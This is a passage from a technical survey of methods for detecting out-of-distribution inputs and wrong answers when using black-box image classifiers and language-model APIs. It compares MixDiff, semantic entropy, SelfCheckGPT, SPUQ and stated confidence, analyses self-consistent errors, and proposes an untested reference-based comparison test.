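MixDiff did better than entropy in every column. It did best without the base score, which the alterations had made misleading. But on altered OOD photographs, it still did worse than random guessing.

An improvement in AUROC that stays below 50% is also weaker evidence than it appears, because replacing entropy with a coin toss would raise the AUROC from 13.8% to 50% without detecting anything. The results with altered ID photographs are more convincing. MixDiff alone raised the AUROC from 47.4% to 61.0% on CIFAR10 and from 36.9% to 58.8% on CIFAR100, and random noise could not have raised it past 50%. Blending seems to undo part of the alteration, perhaps because a blend that gives the target half the weight contains the alteration at half strength.

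In practice, a user is more likely to face a few altered photographs than a complete set. If 10% of the OOD photographs in the CIFAR10 test were altered and no ID photographs were, weighted averages of the table's results would give an AUROC of 82.3% for entropy, 84.8% for MixDiff with entropy and 83.4% for MixDiff alone. MixDiff with entropy would lead entropy alone by 2.5 points instead of 0.8, but its AUROC on the altered photographs would still be only 31.8%.

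The alterations targeted the model's confidence on the original photograph and were not designed to evade MixDiff. Someone who knew about the detector could also try to keep the model confident on the blends, so the results may overstate how well MixDiff would work against a determined opponent.

### Comparing the input with known examples in an open model

A user who cannot inspect the remote model can run a freely available image network on their own computer and use its features to decide whether a photograph resembles their in-distribution examples. This requires no extra API calls, and the local network may represent details that the remote one discards.

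The simplest method, KNN, needs only the distance to the nearest ID examples. MDS++ is a version of Mahalanobis distance that first rescales every feature vector to length one. *CORE* applied these methods to each classifier's own features, not to those of a separate model that checks a remote one. However, the classifiers are openly available, so the results show roughly what a user could achieve with them. The table gives the average AUROC over eight OOD datasets, with ImageNet as ID.

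| Detector | ID examples per class | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 78.8% | 79.9% | 85.0% |
| KNN | About 13 | 73.0% | 44.8% | 83.6% |
| KNN | About 1,300 | 79.5% | 77.8% | 85.9% |
| MDS++ | About 13 | 82.5% | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| CORE | About 13 | 86.7% | 84.3% | 90.7% |

A MixDiff user already has about 15 reference photographs per class. With so few photographs, KNN can be worse than guessing, while MDS++ beats MSP on all three models. CORE does even better, but it needs a classifier for the user's own classes, which the user might have to train. The choice of local model matters about as much as the choice of detector.

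Distance is also a flawed measure because it includes features unrelated to the difference between ID and OOD inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but finding those directions required the OOD photographs. The directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs worse, so a user who does not know which OOD inputs will arrive cannot choose the directions in advance.

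The same paper shows that an input's probability under the ID data, which a generative model learns to estimate, is not enough to tell whether the input is OOD. In its example, ID inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD inputs come from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data gives higher OOD scores to numbers farther from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 gives higher OOD scores to larger numbers and reaches 92.1%. It does better only because the OOD numbers happen to be larger, which again the user would have to know.

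### Proposing names for the missing classes

Another approach is to guess which classes are missing. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents MM-OOD, which uses a multimodal language model (one that accepts pictures as well as text) to name classes that are not on the list. CLIP then compares each photograph with the listed and proposed names.

For near-OOD detection, MM-OOD selects a typical photograph of each listed class, shows it to the multimodal model with the class name, and prompts for visually similar things from different categories. The prompt's example answers for a husky are a grey wolf, a black stone and a red panda. Taken literally, the instruction would rule out "train" for "bus", since both are vehicles, but the wolf example suggests that close relatives are acceptable.

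For far-OOD detection, the names suggested from photographs of the listed classes were too close to those classes. Xu and colleagues therefore have a language model group the listed classes into broad categories and propose something different. An image generator then makes a picture of the proposal, which the multimodal model uses to suggest more names.

The confidence score is the highest probability among the listed names minus a quarter of the highest probability among the proposed ones. Suppose "bus" is a listed name and "train" is a proposed one. A photograph of a train that gets 0.30 for "bus" and 0.60 for "train" scores 0.30 − 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. A photograph of a bus that gets 0.85 for "bus" and 0.10 for "train" scores 0.83. If nobody had proposed "train", the train photograph might get 0.88 for "bus" and 0.07 for "shipping container", another proposed name. It would then score 0.86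 and pass as a bus.

On two small near-OOD tests with 10 and 20 ImageNet classes, a threshold that accepted 95% of ID photographs also accepted an average of 4.5% of OOD photographs. The average was 6.7% for EOE, an earlier method that proposes names from text alone, and 7.4% for MCM. Using the true names of the OOD classes reduced the 4.5% to 0.2%, so most of the remaining errors came from imperfect guesses at those names.

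The advantage was smaller on far-OOD data. Across four collections of birds, cars, food and pets, 1.4% of OOD photographs passed with MM-OOD and 1.6% with MaxLogit, which needs no proposed names. On the birds, Xu and colleagues also tried random dictionary words as the names, and 4.3% of OOD photographs passed, compared with 3.9% for MM-OOD in the same test. Much of the benefit there may come from having many alternative names, whatever they are.

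MM-OOD did poorly on the full ImageNet list, where at best it let through 57.3% of OOD photographs, compared with 58.3% for EOE in the same setting. Xu and colleagues give no MCM result for this test, but MCM (Ming and colleagues, 2022) let through 42.7% with ImageNet and the same version of CLIP. The tests may differ in their details, but the gap is large enough to doubt that proposed names help with 1,000 classes. Some of the names may fit ID photographs just as well as OOD ones.

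Adding a class or name for unfamiliar inputs helps a model catch those that resemble it, but the model can still miss others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

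### What a separate model misses

A local detector scores the photograph, not the remote model's answer. If the remote model labels an ordinary bus "car", the detector will not flag the error, because the photograph is in-distribution. If the detector has only photographs as references, it will reject pencil sketches even when the remote model labels them correctly. If the provider replaces the remote model with a worse one, the local scores will not change. MM-OOD has the same limits when CLIP runs locally, since its results show how well CLIP separates classes, not how reliable another model is.

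The user can avoid some of this if the remote API accepts any list of classes. They can send the proposed names to the remote model, so that it assigns a probability to "train" as well as "bus". A specific name may work better than "other", because the model has probably learned what a train looks like. If the model still gives "bus" the higher probability, the user has the same confident error as before.

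The user can combine the remote model with a local one by flagging a photograph when either the remote model reports low confidence or the local model scores it as unfamiliar. Suppose the remote check misses 40% of OOD photographs and the local check misses 30%. If their errors are independent, both checks miss only 12%. If the remote check misses every photograph that the local check misses, 30% still get through. Models trained on similar internet pictures may well share some errors, so the true figure probably lies in between. Combining the checks can also increase false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of ID photographs, together they wrongly flag up to 10%.

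## Language models that return only text

A chat model asked when a railway station opened can reply with any year, a paragraph of local history or a refusal. It has no list of classes, so the user can't pick reference inputs from a predicted class. Many APIs also return no probabilities, so the user has to judge the answer from its text or from further answers.

Users rarely see a language model's training data, which probably covers so much of the internet that few questions fall clearly outside it. They therefore can't use it to decide what counts as unfamiliar, and have to apply the standard based on validation to their own task. If a bank has tested a chat model on 500 questions about its cards, a question about a lost card is ID and a question about renewing a passport is OOD, even though the model was surely trained on plenty of text about passports.

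An OOD question in this sense may still get a good answer. Most of the methods below estimate whether an answer is right, which is closer to misclassification detection than to OOD detection. They would accept a correct answer about passports and flag a wrong one about cards. Many users would prefer this, but a bank that doesn't want its assistant to discuss passports needs another check, such as using a local model to compare each question with the bank's test questions.

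### Comparing token probabilities with reference inputs

*RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) describes a detector that looks directly for OOD inputs to translation systems and chatbots. The detector needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step of the output, far more than the top five that OpenAI's API has offered.

The version without reference inputs measures how far each of these distributions is from uniform, where every token is equally likely, and averages the distances over the output. Darrin and colleagues describe this average as the model's uncertainty and flag inputs with a high average. But a distribution is farthest from uniform when the model is certain, so the formula as printed flags the inputs on which the model is most confident. A user who expects the model to be less certain on unfamiliar inputs would have to reverse the sign of the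 score.

The version with reference inputs avoids this problem. The user runs the model on known ID inputs and, for each one, averages the token distributions over the whole output. The OOD score of a target is the distance from its own average distribution to the nearest of these. One of the distances they use is the Fisher–Rao distance:

FR(p, q) = (2/π) arccos Σ √(p_i q_i)

The distance between two token distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens and a reference average of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a target with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has a distance of 0.08 from the reference, and one with (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) has a distance of 0.52.

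Darrin and colleagues tested OOD detectors on changes of language, such as Afrikaans text sent to a system for Dutch, and changes of subject, such as medical text. They set the threshold so that at least 80% of ID inputs passed. They found that detectors could discard inputs the model had translated well and keep ones it had translated badly, so they also measured the quality of the translations that remained. They reported that their detector matched translation quality more closely than earlier ones did.

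Because the score is averaged over the output, it reflects the output's subject and language more than its factual accuracy. For example, "The station opened in 1874" and "The station opened in 1881" have nearly the same average distribution, regardless of which year is correct.

### Agreement among repeated answers

If the API returns only text, the user can ask the same question several times. A language model normally samples each token from a probability distribution, so the repeated answers give a rough estimate of the distribution that the API hides.

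*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) looks for hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. The method generates a main answer at a temperature of zero, where the model keeps to its most likely wording, and 20 more samples at a temperature of one, where the wording varies. It then compares each sentence of the main answer with every sample. In the most accurate version, a language model classifies each sample as supporting the sentence or not, and the sentence's score is the share of samples that don't support it. A version that needs less compute uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

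Suppose the station opened in 1881, but the model's main answer is 1874. Five sampled answers give 1874 three times, 1881 once and 1892 once. Two of the five do not support the main answer, so the score is 0.4.

The original test used 238 passages about people and other topics, written by GPT-3. Human annotators judged 73.0% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly false, so guessing would score the same 73.0% on the measure used, the area under the precision–recall curve. The version that used a language model as judge scored 93.4% and the NLI version 92.5%. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored at most 87.5%, and those from LLaMA, an open model standing in for GPT-3, at most 80.9%. These results are from 2023, but they suggest that repeated answers can be more informative than the token probabilities of a single answer.

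Longer answers require more judgments because this method checks each sentence against every sample. A passage in the test had about eight sentences, so checking it against 20 samples takes about 160 judgments, in addition to generating the samples. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 78.3% to 76.5%.

Semantic entropy uses the same kind of samples but measures how widely they disagree. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it in three steps: sample several answers, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1874" and "It opened in 1874" form one group. The original version adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. A user without probabilities can count answers instead:

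SE = −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the share of answers in group k

In the station example, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers were identical and 1.61 if all five were different.

A few samples can miss an answer that the model often gives. If the model gives an answer 20% of the time, five samples miss it in 33% of cases. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists this problem among the method's limitations, along with the loss of detail when answers that partly agree have to go into separate groups.

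*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) limits its claim to confabulations, which it defines as arbitrary and incorrect outputs. A wrong year counts as a confabulation only if it changes from sample to sample.

### Rewording the question

Repeating a question leaves the input unchanged. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, perturb it instead, in the hope that a wrong answer will change when a right one would not. They tried paraphrases, added characters such as extra question marks, and different system messages, the general instructions that come before a user's question. They also varied the temperature. The confidence score is the weighted agreement between the original answer y_0 and the answers to the k perturbed questions:

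c = Σ w_i s(y_0, y_i) / Σ w_i

Here s is the similarity of two answers, and w_i is the similarity of reworded question i to the original, so a poor rewording gets less weight. If four rewordings of the station question produce 1874, 1874, 1881 and 1892, with weights of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, the confidence is 1.85/3.40 = 0.54.

In one example, GPT-3 assigned a 92% probability to the wrong answer, "No", when asked whether Jay-Z would reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Two of four paraphrases changed the answer to "Yes", so the confidence score fell to 0.50. Each of the five answers had a probability of at least 83%, so none would have looked doubtful on its own. However, two of the paraphrases asked whether the event was "likely" or "possible", which is a slightly different question.

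Gao and colleagues tested SPUQ on five models from OpenAI and Google that were current in 2023. Compared with other methods, it cut expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by about half on average. The benefit levelled off at about five perturbed questions.

Better calibration does not by itself mean better detection. Raising the temperature also reduced the calibration error in these tests, so rewording did not cause all of the improvement.

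### Asking the model how sure it is

The cheapest method is to ask the model for a confidence value along with its answer. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares several ways to do this. In the simplest, the model reasons, answers and then gives a percentage. In another, the model gives several candidate answers and a "none of the above" option, with percentages that add up to 100%. For the station, the model might give 55% to 1874, 30% to 1881 and 15% to "none of the above".

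The extra option has the same weakness as the "other" option in OpenAI's Decisions API. Wang and Zhang warn that a stated value may reflect a communication style the model has learned rather than how likely it is to be right. The value also depends on how the request is worded.

### Results on more recent models

Wang and Zhang tested 24 output-only methods on DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and two small Qwen3 models. The open-ended questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and CoQA (questions asked in a conversation). Each test used 500 questions. The methods based on repetition used five samples, and SPUQ used the original question and four rewordings.

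The table gives the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones. The last two columns are averages over the three datasets, calculated from Wang and Zhang's results.

| Method | All four models | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 76.1% | 77.9% | 71.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | 78.3% | 79.1% | 75.0% |
| SPUQ | 77.6% | 77.5% | 76.9% |
| Stated confidence, asked once | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.6% |
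| Stated confidence, five samples | 80.8% | 82.2% | 79.1% |
| Several candidates, asked once | 77.1% | 75.4% | 81.7% |
| Several candidates, five samples | 82.5% | 83.7% | 80.9% |

Asking for several candidates in a single request did slightly better on average than semantic entropy with five samples, and ten points better on GPT-5-mini. It is probably a good first choice for a user with a small budget. Combining it with repetition usually helped, perhaps because the combined score reflects agreement as well as the stated values. Wang and Zhang suggest that even a few inconsistent samples can noticeably lower the combined score.

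SteerConf had the highest average, 82.6%. It repeats the question with instructions that encourage more or less caution, then multiplies the average stated confidence by measures of how stable the confidence and the answer are. It is also a perturbation method without references.

Small differences in these results mean little. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, leaving only 20 to 30 wrong answers, so an AUROC of about 72% has a standard error of roughly six points. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) also found no clear winner among 17 methods ranked over 80 experiments. Its own method had an average rank of 6.3, close to the best at 6.2, but did not differ significantly from semantic entropy.

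### When the wrong answer never changes

Suppose all five samples for the station give the same wrong answer, 1874, and so do all four rewordings. The SelfCheckGPT score and the semantic entropy are then both zero, and SPUQ's confidence is 1. This is the same kind of confident error as the train given a 93% probability of "bus", and these methods can't detect it because they rely on disagreement between answers.

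Tan, Sun and colleagues studied such errors separately in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all meant the same as the model's wrong main answer. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions, and compared two test sets with the same number of errors, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent ones. The table shows their AUROC results averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

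| Method | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 46.3% | 88.2% | Repeated answers |
| Average token probability | 56.3% | 75.4% | Token probabilities |
| Probability that the model calls its answer true | 66.4% | 78.8% | Token probabilities |
| Classifier on internal activations | 74.9% | 88.6% | Activations and labelled answers |
| The same, with a second model's activations | 82.8% | 92.2% | Activations of both models and labelled answers |

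Semantic entropy detected consistent errors with an AUROC between 36% and 54%. The AUROC can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because these errors have an entropy of about zero, while some correct answers vary a little. For example, if every consistent error and 90% of correct answers have zero entropy, the errors tie with those answers and rank below the other 10%, so the AUROC is 45%.

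The model's judgment of its own answer performed better than agreement, though 66% is still poor. This method reads the probability of the token that stands for "true" rather than a percentage the model states, so the table doesn't show how well the stated confidence in Wang and Zhang's tests would detect consistent errors.

Tan and colleagues counted consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. Consistent errors, which are hard to detect, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

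In an invented example, a small model makes 30 inconsistent and five consistent errors per hundred questions, and a larger model makes ten inconsistent and five consistent errors. Consistent errors therefore rise from 14% to 33% of all errors. If semantic entropy performed on each kind of error as it does in the table, its overall AUROC would fall from 82% to 74%, even though the larger model makes fewer errors.

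Wang and Zhang's trivia results fit this pattern. Semantic entropy reached 81% to 82% on the Qwen3 models, which made more mistakes, but only 73% on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 71% on GPT-5-mini. The HotpotQA results show no such trend, and Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini may vary its wording more, which interferes with methods that compare answers. None of the studies discussed here gives the rate of consistent errors for a current commercial model. A user can measure it by taking validated questions that the model got wrong and repeating each one 15 times.

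Rewording might expose some errors that repetition misses, as it did with Jay-Z. Tan and colleagues tested only repetition, so their results don't show how many consistent errors would persist after rewording. SPUQ beat semantic entropy by five points on GPT-5-mini, but the two methods also compare answers differently, so rewording may not explain the gap.

Comparing answers with those of a second model is more promising. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. Sending each question to both models and flagging any disagreement should catch most of these errors, but it will also raise false alarms when only the second model is wrong.

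The second model can also read the first model's answer instead of producing its own. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on a second model's activations while it processed the question and the first model's answer. An API user could do this with a local model. The classifier detected errors that Qwen2.5-7B made consistently on science questions with an AUROC of 87.4% when the second model was Llama3.1-70B, and 81.3% when it was a Llama model with three billion parameters. Semantic entropy reached 47.8% on the same errors. Training the classifier requires answers labelled right or wrong, and these results come from training and testing on the same dataset.

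### A comparison test for text generators

SPUQ perturbs the question and RAINPROOF uses references, but neither does both. A text version of MixDiff would make the same change to the target question and to similar questions that the model is known to answer correctly, then flag the target if its answer changes more than the other answers do.

Some kinds of answer are more likely than others to stay the same after a change. A model that guesses between "yes" and "no" agrees with its earlier answer half the time by chance, but one that guesses a year rarely does. Agreement of 60% would therefore be more alarming for a yes-or-no question than for a date. Using references with the same kind of answer could correct for this.

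The test would need three things.

- **Matched questions.** The references should come from the user's validated task and have known answers that the model gets right. They should resemble the target in subject, length and kind of answer, and the model should repeat its answer to them about as often before any change.
- **An identical change.** A paraphrase of one question can't be applied to another, but a fixed instruction or an added passage can. For station dates, the passage might describe a third station that opened in 1892, as long as it doesn't help to answer either question.
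- **A measure of change.** The simplest is the share of answers after the change that still mean the same as the answer before it, judged by an NLI model or a language model.

Let c(x, a) be this share for question x with added passage a. With N passages and M references, the score is

D = (1/N) Σ_i [ (1/M) Σ_m c(x_m, a_i) − c(x_t, a_i) ]

A higher D means the target's answer is less stable than those of the references. Suppose the references' answers stay the same 90% of the time. If the target's answer stays 1874 only 45% of the time, D is 0.45. If it stays the same 85% of the time, D is 0.05. As in MixDiff, the user could multiply D by a constant and add the result to a base score such as semantic entropy.

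With five passages and four samples for each, testing a target takes 20 calls beyond those for the original answer. Each kind of question also needs 15 references, which take 300 calls in advance. Twenty calls give only a rough estimate. Even if the samples are independent, an agreement of 85% has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so a D of 0.05 can't be distinguished from zero.

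The main difficulty is finding fair references. Questions with known answers tend to concern well-documented facts, and the model may be less likely to change its answers to these than its correct answers about obscure facts. The test could then flag correct answers because the facts are obscure. As with photographs, using the same references and passages for all questions about station dates would not change the order of those questions.

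The test catches consistent errors only if an added passage changes a wrong answer more easily than a right one. A misconception that appears on thousands of web pages may be more stable than a correct date that appears on three. If the answer 1874 is as hard to change as the correct reference answers, D is zero and the test misses the error.

No method that Wang and Zhang describe makes this comparison, nor does any other study discussed in this section, so the design is untested. The most similar method in their survey is APRICOT, which groups similar questions and trains a model to predict confidence from the share of each group that the language model answered correctly, but it doesn't perturb the questions. The MixDiff experiments on customers' messages perturbed both target and references, but they used a classifier that chose from a fixed list of intents.

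A first test could use questions with known answers and give every method the same number of calls. It would compare D with the target's agreement alone, and with a version of D that uses references from unrelated kinds of question. If matched references did no better than either, they would not be worth collecting. The test should report results separately for consistent and inconsistent errors, because a method could improve the average while missing every consistent error.
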